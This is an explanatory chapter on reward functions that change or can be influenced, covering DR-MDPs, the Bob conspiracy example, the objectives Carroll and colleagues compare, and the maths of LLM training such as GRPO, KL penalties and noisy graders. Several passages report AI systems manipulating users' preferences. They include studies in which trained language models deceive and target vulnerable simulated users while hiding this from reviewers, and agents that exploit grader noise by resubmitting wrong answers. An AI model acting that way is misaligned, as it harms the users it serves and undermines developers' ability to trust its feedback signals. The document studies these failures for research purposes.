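A hand count is a good check on the robot's reward because the number of cans doesn't depend on who counts them. A reward based on a person's judgement can change even when the outcome doesn't. Suppose the office staff rate each of the robot's searches. In the first week the noise irritates them, and they give a search −1. A month later they are used to the noise, and they give +1 to a search with the same battery levels and number of cans. A single function R(s,a,s') can't represent both ratings, because it assigns only one number to each transition.

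A clock in the state would be enough if the staff were going to change their minds on a known date whatever the robot did. But here the robot's own searches weakened their objections, and a noisier robot might have strengthened them. The robot's policy therefore affects its scores both directly and by changing the people who give them. Everitt and colleagues identify reward tampering by asking which reward function the user intended, but here the irritated staff and the contented staff both have some claim to be the user.

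### A model with several reward functions

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) includes the person's changing judgement in its model, the Dynamic Reward MDP (DR-MDP), which has five parts.

- S is the set of states of the world.
- Theta is the set of evaluators. Each evaluator, theta, is one condition the person can be in, including any preferences, beliefs and emotions that affect their scores.
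- A is the set of actions.
- P(s',theta'|s,theta,a) is the probability that the world moves to s' and the person to theta' when the agent takes action a. An action can therefore change the world, the person or both.
- R_theta(s,a,s') is a family of reward functions, one for each evaluator.

With one evaluator, this is an ordinary MDP. With two or more, the definition doesn't specify which reward function should score which step. Any of them can score any transition, including transitions that happen while the person is in a different condition. For example, the staff, while irritated, may have firm views about how noisy the robot should be next month, even though they would no longer mind the noise by then.

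Carroll and colleagues use "a person's reward function" to mean whatever the best available learning method would infer about that person at that time. A bad mood or a false belief can therefore show up as a different reward function. They think modeling beliefs separately is important, but doubt that anyone can fully separate preferences from everything else that affects a person's answers.

The evaluator can also be a program. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model on people's comparisons and then train a policy to score well on it. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this reward becomes dynamic when developers retrain the reward model as the policy changes.

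A policy is optimal for an evaluator if it maximizes the expected sum of that evaluator's scores over the whole run, even if the person changes along the way. A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal for every evaluator the person could become. Different scores alone don't make it ambiguous. For example, if getting used to the robot merely doubled every score, the staff would want the same policy before and after.

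### The conspiracy example

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing him the theories makes him a conspiracy theorist from the next step on, and doing nothing returns him to his original views. The original Bob scores each showing at −100, even when he would already be a conspiracy theorist. The influenced Bob scores each showing at +100.

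Suppose doing nothing always scores 0, which fits the optimal policies that Carroll and colleagues list. Then the best policy under the original Bob's reward function is never to show the theories, while the best under the influenced Bob's is always to show them. No policy is optimal for both, so the model is normatively ambiguous.

One way to settle the matter is to let Bob score each step as he is at that moment. Carroll and colleagues call this the real-time reward objective. The original Bob scores the first showing and the influenced Bob scores the rest, so always influencing him for H steps gives

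−100 + 100 × (H − 1) = 100 × H − 200.

Influence gives a total of −100 over one step, 0 over two and 100 over three. Its total is higher than that of doing nothing for any horizon longer than two steps. Over ten steps, the totals depend on whose scores are counted.

| Whose scores count | Always influence | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The original Bob's, throughout | −1,000 | 0 |
| The influenced Bob's, throughout | 1,000 | 0 |
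| Bob's at each moment | 800 | 0 |

In an endless run with a discount, the real-time return of always influencing is

−100 + 100 × (gamma + gamma² + …) = 100 × (2 × gamma − 1) / (1 − gamma),

which is positive exactly when gamma is above 0.5. If the original Bob gave 10 for each step of doing nothing instead of 0, the threshold would rise only to 0.55. A designer who sets gamma to 0.9 for ordinary reasons is well above both.

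Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning come close to this objective. The reward is usually engagement, such as clicks, and users click according to their tastes at the time. The system can exploit the way those tastes change, as it can any other regularity in its environment.

### Adding up different evaluators' scores

The real-time total adds the original Bob's −100 to the influenced Bob's +100 as if both used the same scale. But rescaling one evaluator's scores doesn't change how that evaluator ranks policies, so we can't determine from Bob's preferences how to convert one scale into the other. If we divide the influenced Bob's scores by 10, he still wants to see conspiracy theories at every step. But at gamma = 0.9, the return from always influencing him falls from 800 to −100 + 10 × 9 = −10, and doing nothing becomes the better policy.

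A defender of the real-time objective might reply that if the original Bob really objects, he should give a penalty large enough to outweigh all later gains. But the influenced Bob could then raise his scores, the original Bob would have to increase his penalty again, and the escalation would never end. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting.

They also give an example in which the real-time objective favors a plan that both evaluators rate lower than doing nothing. The original evaluator gives 5 for doing nothing and 0 for influence, while the influenced evaluator gives 25 and 20, so both prefer doing nothing by 5 points. Over ten steps, the real-time objective gives 50 for never influencing the person and 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185 for influencing them nine times and doing nothing at the last step. If each evaluator scored the whole run, the original would give the influencing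 plan 5 and doing nothing 50, and the influenced one would give them 205 and 250.

The agent gains by moving the person into a condition in which all the numbers are higher. Carroll and colleagues think the agent should respect a judgement on which all the person's selves agree, though they consider the argument that the influence is worthwhile because higher numbers mean a happier person.

### Scoring by the initial evaluator

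We can avoid mixing scales by letting the initial evaluator score every step. If Bob starts with his original views, the agent does nothing. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, it shows him theories at every step. If he then returned to his original views by chance, the agent would ignore his objections and influence him to become a conspiracy theorist again. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob for his preferences again every month may not help, because by then the agent has kept him a conspiracy theorist who asks for more theories.

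Lock-in can be harmful even when nobody has manipulated the person beforehand. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot trained on a reward model of one user, Charlie, who currently endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would encourage those patterns, even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them.

Scoring by the initial evaluator doesn't guarantee that the agent leaves the person's preferences alone. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek badly wants to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that maximizes his initial scores encourages him to become a poet and keeps encouraging him afterwards, while he rates his new life at −10 per step. Derek initially gives his highest scores to a life that would change his preferences, so the agent has a reason to change them even though it ignores his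 later scores.

### Eight objectives and how they fail

To say that an agent has influenced someone, we need to know how the person would have changed without it. Carroll and colleagues use an inaction policy as the baseline, in which the agent always does nothing, and call the resulting sequence of evaluators the natural reward evolution. A policy influences the person if it changes the probabilities of these sequences relative to the baseline. This definition also covers side effects that bring the agent no reward. The choice of baseline is often debatable. A recommender, for example, has to show something. In one example, they treat showing ordinary news as inaction, a choice they describe as somewhat arbitrary.

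They compare eight objectives, several of which depend on this baseline.

| Objective | Whose scores count | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The evaluator at each step | Turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, because his later scores repay the initial loss |
| Final reward | The evaluator at the end of the run, for every step | Makes influencing Bob worthwhile even over a single step, because the original Bob's scores never count |
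| Initial reward | The evaluator at the start, for every step | Locks in early preferences, or leads someone like Derek into a life he dislikes |
| Natural shifts reward | The evaluators the person would have had under inaction, weighted by probability | Gives up on improving the person's judgement beyond its natural course, and still makes Derek a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | The evaluator at each step, but the agent must leave the natural reward evolution unchanged | Often allows nothing but inaction |
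| Myopic reward | The evaluator at each step, with no thought for later steps | Chooses clickbait, and can't carry out longer plans |
| Privileged reward | One evaluator that the designer considers correct | Requires the designer to know which one is correct, and can still move the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every evaluator the person could become | Often allows nothing but inaction, because any evaluator can block a policy |

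Carroll and colleagues propose ParetoUD, which accepts a policy only if every evaluator rates it at least as highly as inaction. They call this property unambiguous desirability (UD). From the policies that pass, ParetoUD chooses a Pareto efficient one, meaning that no other passing policy is better for one evaluator and at least as good for all the rest. In their example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an assistant can persuade Taylor either way. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which career is better, but every evaluator considers staying undecided the worst outcome. ParetoUD therefore allows the assistant to encourage either career.

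The other seven objectives can all lead to policies that some evaluator rates below inaction. ParetoUD prevents this by letting every possible evaluator veto a policy. But even an evaluator that only gross manipulation could produce can then block a policy that would help the person as they are now. In Bob's case, the original Bob rejects any influence, so only inaction remains. Carroll and colleagues suggest that when no other policy passes, designers should ask whether to build the system at all.

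### Shorter and longer horizons

Influencing Bob raises the agent's total reward only from the third step, so a designer might shorten the horizon. This leaves too little time for some kinds of influence to make up for the reward they lose at first. It also rules out others altogether, since an agent that optimizes over five steps can't learn a form of influence that takes six.

Carroll and colleagues prove a result about the opposite direction for finite, deterministic models with two evaluators, in which the change from one to the other is permanent. If the average real-time reward after the change is higher than the best average without it, influence is optimal for every sufficiently long horizon. The extra reward grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the reward lost in bringing about the change stays fixed. Bob can change back, so the theorem doesn't apply to him directly,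 but influence increases total reward in his case for the same reason.

A short horizon can also leave out the later harms of influence. Clickbait gets more engagement now but leaves users disillusioned with the recommendations, so an agent that looks one step ahead chooses it, while one that plans further ahead mostly avoids it. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. Carroll and colleagues warn that a horizon long enough to discourage clickbait might also be long enough for a recommender to learn to foster addiction.

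There may be no simple threshold. In one constructed example, doing nothing scores 1 per step, while influence scores −10 for each of the first two steps and then 9, 8, 7 and so on.

| Horizon | Influence | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 6 | 10 | 6 |
| 15 | 19 | 15 |
| 16 | 15 | 16 |

Influence is optimal only for horizons from 6 to 15 steps, so tests at 5 and 20 steps would not reveal it.

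It also isn't always obvious how far ahead a system is optimizing. A recommender that picks the video predicted to lead to the most watch time over the whole session appears to make one choice at a time. But if its developers repeatedly retrain the predictions on data from the latest version and let the recommender choose by the new predictions, they are carrying out a form of Howard's policy iteration. If the predictions are accurate and the environment is stable, the recommender converges to the policy a long-term planner would choose. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that good predictions are hard to obtain and that users' behaviour probably isn't stable.

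### Putting the evaluator into the state

A natural objection is that none of this needs a new formalism. A memory bit or a running total in the state can make a history-dependent reward Markov again, so the modeller could add the evaluator in the same way and write

R((s,theta),a,(s',theta')) = R_theta(s,a,s').

This is one fixed reward function on an ordinary MDP, so the usual theorems apply. It is also the real-time objective. In Bob's enlarged model, influence leads to a state in which further influence yields more reward, just as recharging leads the robot to a state in which searching yields more. A planner treats the two cases alike, so changing Bob's mind becomes as legitimate a way to get reward as charging a battery.

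The formula scores each step using theta, the evaluator before the step, but it could have used theta', the evaluator after the step. With theta', even the first showing earns +100, and influencing Bob is optimal over a single step. Both versions are valid MDPs with fixed rewards.

Carroll and colleagues prove that any objective that scores whole runs can be written as an MDP. The state records the full history, and the only reward is the run's score, given at the end. The proof doesn't directly cover the constrained and ParetoUD objectives, which place conditions on a policy's probabilities or averages instead of scoring individual runs. Where the proof applies, the objection is mathematically correct, but a modeller has to choose the scores before building the MDP.

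The structure of the model doesn't determine this choice either. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want to be nudged while she is tired, but once she has exercised she is glad of it and wants more. They treat this model as mathematically identical to Bob's, yet many people would approve of the nudge and not of the conspiracy theories. An objective that depends only on the structure must favor influence in both cases or in neither. Carroll and colleagues concede that a fuller description could distinguish the cases, but they doubt that designers can capture every morally relevant detail in practice.

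*Constructive Alignment* (2026) takes the same view that alignment is underdetermined until someone decides which of a person's changing preferences count. It also describes how familiar methods make this decision implicitly: learning from demonstrations favours a person's early preferences, RLHF favours later or retrospective judgements, and typical recommender objectives favour immediate engagement.

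### Experiments on influence

The examples of Bob, Derek and Diana show that influencing the evaluator can be optimal, but not that a learning program would discover this strategy. Most of the experimental evidence comes from simulated people.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), an earlier paper by Carroll, Dragan, Russell and Hadfield-Menell, studied simulated users whose preferences change over time. The researchers trained a model to infer users' preferences from their interactions and to predict how those preferences would develop under a different recommender. Its predictions were good enough to estimate preference changes under recommenders that had not supplied its data. The researchers then trained recommenders with a penalty for moving preferences away from users' initial preferences and from their estimated natural shifts. With the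 penalty, preferences stayed closer to both. Myopic recommenders, which pursued the penalized objective one step at a time, behaved somewhat arbitrarily.

The researchers could check these predictions because they knew how their simulated users' preferences changed, which nobody knows for real users. The natural shifts also came from a recommender that chose content at random, and random content still influences people. The penalty therefore involves a decision about which changes are acceptable.

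*Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) argues that systems optimizing long-term engagement are bound to exploit changes in preferences. A shop's recommender could learn to shift customers' tastes towards whatever sells best, without anyone intending it. Carroll and colleagues, however, say it remains an open empirical question whether deployed systems discover harmful long-term strategies.

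The evidence from language models is more direct. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) used reinforcement learning to train models on feedback from simulated users, in settings based on practical uses. The models reliably learned to game the feedback in extreme ways, including manipulation and deception. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to identify and target those users while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

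Manipulation can raise a model's average rating more easily if the model targets vulnerable users. Suppose manipulation raises a vulnerable user's rating by g and lowers any other user's rating by l. If 2% of users are vulnerable, manipulating everyone raises the average rating only when 0.02 × g is larger than 0.98 × l, so g has to be more than 49 times l. A model that can tell the users apart can manipulate only the vulnerable ones, which raises the average for any positive g. Targeting also makes the behaviour harder to find. Someone who reads 100 randomly chosen conversations has a 13% chance of seeing no vulnerable users (0.98^100).

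The users were simulated, so these experiments don't measure how many real people are vulnerable to manipulation, or to which kinds. They do show that a model rewarded only for positive feedback can learn to manipulate users even when nobody asks it to.

Researchers can influence evaluators too. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) considers influencing people so that their comparisons of short clips of behaviour fit the formula that a learning program assumes. One such formula compares the total reward in each clip, and another compares regret, or how far the behaviour in each clip falls short of the best available.

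The two formulas can give opposite answers for the can-collecting robot. On a low battery, waiting for one step earns 1 and recharging earns 0, so someone who compares rewards prefers the clip of the robot waiting. But recharging is the best action, and waiting first lowers the expected return by 0.65 at gamma = 0.9, so someone who compares regret prefers the clip of it recharging. If researchers train the staff to compare regret instead of rewards, the staff's answers will reverse even though their reward function hasn't changed. A learning program that doesn't account for the training could wrongly infer that what the staff want has changed.

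## Applying the formalism to the training of language models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback treats a language model as the agent in an MDP. The same setup covers training on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program can check. In this MDP the transitions are trivial and almost every reward is 0. Several common training methods also use numbers that aren't a fixed function R(s,a,s') of the transition.

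### One token per step

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* (Murphy, 2025) defines the MDP this way.

- The state s_t is the prompt followed by the tokens written so far.
- The action a_t is the next token, so the language model itself is the policy.
- The transition appends the token to the text, with probability 1.
- The reward is 0 until the model writes an end marker. The answer then receives its score.

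Suppose the prompt asks for the can-collecting robot's return from two searches that bring in 2 cans each, with gamma at 0.9. The correct answer is 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8, and a checking program gives a reward of 1 for that answer and 0 for any other.

Because every transition is certain, the probability of a trajectory is the product of the token probabilities. The state contains the whole text, so a score that depends on the entire answer is Markov without extra memory. The text also shows how many tokens the model has used, so the state doesn't need a separate step counter to enforce a fixed length limit. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^50 possible texts of ten tokens. No table can hold their values, so training has to rely on neural networks or fresh samples.

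### Whole answers and turns

A modeller can also treat the complete answer as one action. The prompt is then the only state, and the run ends after one step. This kind of problem is called a contextual bandit. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes conventional training on preferences in this form and contrasts it with agents that act over many steps.

At gamma = 1, the one-step and token-level models give every policy the same expected score, but they can lead to different algorithms. Training programs often make several updates from one batch of answers, and they correct for the changing policy by weighting each sample by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. If each of 1,000 tokens becomes 0.1% more likely, every token's ratio is 1.001, but the whole answer's ratio is 1.001^1000, or about 2.72. As Murphy explains, GRPO (Group Relative Policy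 Optimization) applies the correction to each token, while GSPO (Group Sequence Policy Optimization) uses a root of the whole answer's ratio, in this example the 1,000th. "Group Sequence Policy Optimization" argues that a token-level correction doesn't suit a score for the whole answer and can make training unstable.

When the model can run commands or browse websites, modellers usually count each complete message as one action. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) gives typical lengths for both kinds of training.

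| | One token per step | One answer per step | One turn per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Prompt and text so far | Prompt | Conversation, files, web pages and other surroundings |
| Action | Next token | Complete answer | Complete message, often with a command |
| Transition | Appends the token | Ends the run | Depends on the tool or website, often at random |
| Typical number of steps | About 500 to more than 30,000 | 1 | 10 to more than 100 |

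*SAPO* (2026) uses an MDP that treats each turn as one step and gives a score at the end. Each message contains reasoning and a command, and only the command reaches the environment. Zhang instead uses a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which the agent receives an observation that may reveal only part of the state. For a programming agent, for example, the observation leaves out the contents of files it hasn't opened.

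*AgentGym-RL* (2025) and *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also use POMDPs, but they assume that transitions are deterministic. This is reasonable for a text game in which "go south" always leads to the same garden, but less so for a website that is sometimes unavailable.

The text the model reads may not contain everything it has observed. In *Agent-R1* (2025), a program can summarize or reorganize earlier messages before the next turn. If the summary omits a failed command, two different histories can produce the same text, so the text is no longer a Markov state. The modeller should then treat the full log and the hidden parts of the environment as the state, and the summary as an observation.

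### Why gamma is usually 1

At gamma = 0.99, a score of 1 on the thousandth token is worth 0.99^999, or about 0.00004, at the first token. Zhang reports that DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason before answering, averaged about 23,000 tokens on problems from the 2025 AIME mathematics competition. Over that length, the same discount reduces a score of 1 to about 10^−100. Every answer ends, so the sum is finite without a discount, and length does not normally make a correct answer less correct. Developers therefore usually set gamma to 1.

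In *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, Hanna and Corrado (2025) show how discounting discourages reasoning. They add thought actions to an MDP. These actions change the agent's internal state but neither earn rewards nor affect the environment. They prove that an optimal policy never takes a thought action. If it thought for k steps before acting, its value would be gamma^k times the value of taking the same actions immediately.

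Thinking can still help a policy that isn't yet optimal. In Hanna and Corrado's example, an agent on a line of ten positions starts in a thought state in which it walks away from the goal, but it can switch to another in which it walks towards it. After one round of policy iteration, the agent has learned to switch thought states first. After ten rounds, it walks straight to the goal without thinking. A language model facing a hard problem resembles the agent in the early rounds, because it can't yet produce the right answer directly.

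With a discount, k thinking tokens that raise the chance of success from p to q are worthwhile only if gamma^k × q is greater than p. At gamma = 0.99, 500 tokens multiply the value of success by 0.0066, so they wouldn't be worthwhile even if they raised the chance from 1% to 100%. At gamma = 1, any improvement is enough, but useless thinking doesn't lower the return. Developers who want shorter answers can subtract an explicit length penalty from the reward, which Bista includes among the usual components of a reward for reasoning.

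Discounting per turn has a milder effect than discounting per token. Zhang cites a programming setup in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. With a discount factor of 0.99 per turn, a score at the end of 64 turns keeps 0.53 of its value when discounted back to the start.

### Splitting one score over many tokens

A single score doesn't show which tokens helped. One way to divide it is to compare the expected score before and after each token. Let v(s) be the expected final score when the current policy continues from text s, and let v of a finished answer be its actual score. The credit for the token at step t is

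c_t = v(s_{t+1}) − v(s_t).

This is potential-based shaping with v as the potential, gamma = 1 and a final potential of 0. It therefore leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, and the intermediate values cancel in the sum:

c_0 + c_1 + … + c_{H−1} = v(s_H) − v(s_0) = score − v(s_0).

Suppose the model answers the question about the robot correctly half of the time. One correct answer might receive these credits, grouped by sentence.

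| Text added | v before | v after | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each search brings in 2 cans. | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| The second search counts for 0.9 as much. | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| The return is 3.8. | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 |

The credits add up to 0.5, which is the score of 1 minus the starting value of 0.5. Since the transition is certain and the intermediate reward is 0, each credit equals q(s,a) − v(s), the action's advantage over the policy's average choice. The credits measure changes in this policy's chance of success, not the logical importance of each step. The calculation needs the first sentence, but that sentence gets no credit because the model would almost always have used that fact.

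A correct total doesn't show that the credit is split correctly among the tokens, because the sum would be the same whatever the intermediate values were. If they were all 0.5, for example, the last token would receive all the credit.

When an agent uses tools, a difference in value also includes luck in how the tools respond. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of success before it queries a database. The query raises the chance to 70% if the server responds, which happens nine times in ten, and lowers it to 20% otherwise. The query is a good action because its expected value is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.65, which is higher than 0.6. But when the server fails, the difference is 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4. The action contributes +0.05 of this, and the server's failure contributes −0.45.

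The values also have to be estimated. VinePPO, a method Murphy describes, does this by feeding a partial answer back to the model, sampling several continuations and averaging their scores. With nine continuations and a true value of 0.5, the standard error is 0.17, which is larger than the change in value from many tokens. Zhang warns that feeding the text back doesn't restore the exact internal state the model had during generation, let alone any files or web pages the agent has changed.

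Logs of past runs may not show even whether an action deserves positive or negative credit. In Zhang's example, a hidden coin decides which of two actions an agent takes, the preceding text is always the same, and every run succeeds. The second action might have failed whenever the coin chose the first, which would make the first better on average. Or the first might have failed whenever the coin chose the second, which would make it worse. The logs would be identical in both cases. This problem can arise when the logs record people who could see more than the text shows. It doesn't arise when the model samples its action from probabilities that depend only on the text, because the choice is then unrelated to the hidden coin.

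Some developers instead train a process reward model, which scores the intermediate steps of an answer. Adding these scores to the final reward usually changes the objective, because the step scores don't cancel out. In one formula from Bista's textbook, each step's reward is the logarithm of its estimated probability of being correct. Ten steps at 90% each add up to −1.05, so a correct ten-step solution with a final reward of 1 totals −0.05, which is less than the total of 0 for an empty answer.

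### From scores to updates

Most training programs sample answers and change the probability of each answer y in proportion to a signal A. The average update is

average of A × gradient of log pi(y|x),

where x is the prompt and the gradient is the direction in which to change the network's parameters. If A is the raw return, this is the gradient of the expected return. Subtracting a constant from A leaves the average the same, because the gradient of log pi(y|x) averages to 0 over the policy's own answers. (Their probabilities always add up to 1, so no change of parameters can raise the total.)

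Because of this formula, a departure from R(s,a,s') may either change only how noisy the gradient estimate is or change the objective that training optimizes.

### A penalty for moving away from a reference model

A policy that maximizes a learned reward can exploit the reward model's errors. Developers therefore often penalize it for moving away from a reference model pi_ref, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The training program subtracts

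beta × log[pi(a|s) / pi_ref(a|s)]

from the reward for each token, where beta sets the strength of the penalty. The average of this logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models. Bista describes the usual arrangement, in which the reward model's score arrives at the end and the penalty applies to every token.

A fixed R(s,a,s') can't contain the KL penalty, because the penalty for the same token grows as the policy makes that token more likely. Augmenting the state doesn't help, since the text doesn't record the policy's probabilities. But one of the penalty's two terms, beta × log pi_ref(a|s), is a fixed function of state and action, so it can go into the reward. The other, −beta × log pi(a|s), becomes a bonus for randomness when averaged over the policy's actions. An MDP with such a bonus is called a regularized MDP, and it has its own version of the Bellman equation.

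The penalty therefore changes the objective, but the new objective is well defined. Murphy derives its solution for whole answers:

pi*(y|x) is proportional to pi_ref(y|x) × exp(score / beta).

Suppose the reference model answers the question about the robot correctly 20% of the time. With beta = 0.5, the optimal policy gives the correct answer a weight of 0.2 × e² = 1.48 and the wrong answers a total weight of 0.8, so it answers correctly 65% of the time. With beta = 0.1, it answers correctly 99.98% of the time. An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that is deterministic, but here the optimal policy is random whenever the reference model is random.

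During an update, a program can treat the penalty as an ordinary number and subtract it from the score, because the derivative of the penalty averages to 0, for the same reason that a constant's contribution to the update does. But the program has to recompute the penalty as the policy changes. The two models are usually identical at the start of training, so every token's penalty is 0, and a program that kept using those values would never restrain the policy.

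Differentiating the sampled logarithm directly, instead of using it as part of the signal, is a mistake. Its gradient averages to 0 over the current policy's samples, so the term adds noise without restraining the policy. One of Bista's code listings for GRPO has this form. Murphy notes a related problem with GRPO's usual estimator, which has a biased gradient even though its average equals the KL divergence.

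### Scores normalized within a group

GRPO, which DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero, samples a group of answers to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the model gives four answers to the question about the robot.

| Answer | Raw return | Minus the group mean | Minus the mean of the other three | Group-normalized |
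|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 4 (no discount) | 0 | −0.5 | −0.67 | −1 |
| 3.42 (one discount too many) | 0 | −0.5 | −0.67 | −1 |
| 3.8 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 1 |

The mean is 0.5. The standard deviation is also 0.5 if the program divides the sum of squared deviations by the group size, as Bista's code does. Dividing by one less than the group size would give a standard deviation of 0.58 and signals of ±0.87. With raw returns, the update raises the probability of the two correct answers and doesn't directly change that of the wrong ones, which normalized signals would lower. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same signal, so it also lowers the probability of a correct first sentence in a wrong answer.

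A normalized signal isn't the return of a trajectory, because it depends on the other answers in the group. The same correct answer gets 1 in this group, where two of the four answers are correct, 0.58 if three are correct, and 0 if all four are. Adding the other answers to the state wouldn't turn the signals into useful rewards, because the signals in every group add up to 0, whatever the model writes. They are meaningful only as part of an estimate of the gradient.

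Subtracting the mean reward of the other answers changes only the noise in this estimate, because that mean doesn't depend on the answer being scored. Subtracting the mean of the whole group also shrinks the average update, to three quarters of its size in a group of four, which has the same effect as a smaller learning rate.

Dividing by the standard deviation changes the objective when the model trains on many prompts. If the model answers a prompt correctly with probability p, the standard deviation in a large group is close to the square root of p × (1 − p). Dividing the gradient of p by this number gives the gradient of 2 × arcsin(√p), so training maximizes the average of 2 × arcsin(√p) over prompts instead of the average of p.

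For example, one change to the model might raise the success rate on a medium prompt from 50% to 60%, while another raises it on a hard prompt from 1% to 5%. The first change adds more to the average score, but the second adds more to the new objective (0.25 versus 0.20). If the model could improve on every prompt independently, both objectives would have the same best policy. They conflict because all prompts share one network. No fixed reward can express the new objective as an expected return, since an expected return is linear in the probabilities of outcomes and the arcsine is not.

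The division can also magnify minor parts of a score. Bista's teaching code gives 1 for a correct answer and up to 0.5 for format. If all four answers are wrong and only one has the right format, the scores are 0.5, 0, 0 and 0, and the well-formatted wrong answer gets a signal of 1.73. A correct answer among three wrong ones would get the same signal if none of the four received a format reward. A variant called Dr GRPO omits the division and so avoids both effects.

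GRPO also divides each answer's update by its length, so that long answers don't dominate. For a fixed baseline b, this amounts to maximizing (score − b)/length. With b = 0.5, a wrong answer of 100 tokens counts as −0.005 and one of 1,000 tokens as −0.0005, so training pushes the model to make its wrong answers longer.

### Reward models retrained during the run

A reward model that stays frozen during training is a fixed reward function, even if it represents people's preferences badly. Developers have good reason to retrain it, because the policy starts to produce answers unlike those the reward model was trained on, which is why Bista recommends repeatedly collecting new comparisons.

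Each time developers retrain the reward model, they replace the objective. If they had prepared all the reward models in advance, adding the round number to the state would restore a fixed reward function. In practice, the policy's answers supply the comparisons for the next round, so the next reward model depends on the policy. The state then has to include the reward model and its data, and a run has to span several rounds. Ordinary training doesn't optimize over such a run. Each answer ends before the next retraining, so the model gets no reward for influencing that retraining. Training over a longer horizon could reward such influence, which raises the problems of reward tampering and influence on users.

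Retraining can reverse the order of two answers even if the annotators' preferences stay the same. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, give an example in which a group of annotators prefers answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each with probability 2/3. No scalar reward fits all three results. In the usual model of comparisons, a probability of 2/3 means that the two rewards differ by log 2. The differences A − B, B − C and C − A must add up to 0, but here they would add up to 3 log 2.

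If people compare only A with B and B with C in the first round, the reward model fits the data perfectly by scoring A higher than C by 2 × log 2. It then predicts that people prefer A to C 80% of the time, but they prefer C two-thirds of the time. If the policy later stops producing B, the new data contain only comparisons of A with C, and the retrained model scores C higher.

Average scores aren't comparable between reward models trained in different rounds. Comparisons between answers to the same prompt determine only the differences between their scores, so a retrained reward model could add 5 to every score and fit the comparisons just as well. A rise in the average score after retraining is therefore not evidence of better answers. Scoring old and new answers with the same saved reward model avoids this problem, but the scores are still subject to that model's errors.

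For changing objectives, Murphy describes dynamic regret, which compares an agent with the best policy for each period instead of the best fixed policy. By this measure, the robot that took 110 steps to switch to waiting after the office emptied has a regret of 60 instead of −213. The robot that never switched has a regret of 273 instead of 0.

### Graders that vary between calls

Many developers use a second language model as the grader, and it may pass an answer on one call and fail it on the next. If its chance of passing each answer stays the same, the joint distribution p(s',r|s,a) covers this variation, and averaging gives a fixed reward. Using the varying scores instead of their average only adds noise to the gradient. The average can still differ from the intended score. A grader that passes correct answers 90% of the time and wrong ones 20% of the time still scores correct answers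 higher on average, but the gap shrinks from 1 to 0.7. It would give all four answers about the robot their true scores (1, 0, 0 and 1) only 52% of the time.

Random variation in grading changes the objective if the agent can exploit it. Suppose a wrong answer has an independent 20% chance of passing each time it is submitted. An agent that can submit it up to five times will get it passed with probability 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. The modeller then has to include resubmission among the actions and the number of attempts left in the state. With these additions the model is correct, but the optimal policy may be to resubmit wrong answers.

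The score can also vary with the machine that runs the grader. Bista's example for programming tasks gives a score of 0 if the tests take longer than three seconds, so a correct but slow program might pass on an idle computer and fail on a busy one. If the policy's own slow programs keep the computer busy, the score of one answer depends on the others, and a decision process that models each answer separately has no fixed reward function. Reserving computing time for each test would remove this dependence.

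Zhang treats the grader and its noise as part of the definition of credit, so the same token can have different credit under different graders. If a software update changes the grader, the change is equivalent to retraining a reward model, so the log should record the grader's version. Developers can detect an unannounced change by regularly regrading a saved set of answers. If 90% of 100 saved correct answers normally pass, the standard error is 3 percentage points, so a fall to 75% would be far too large to attribute to chance.
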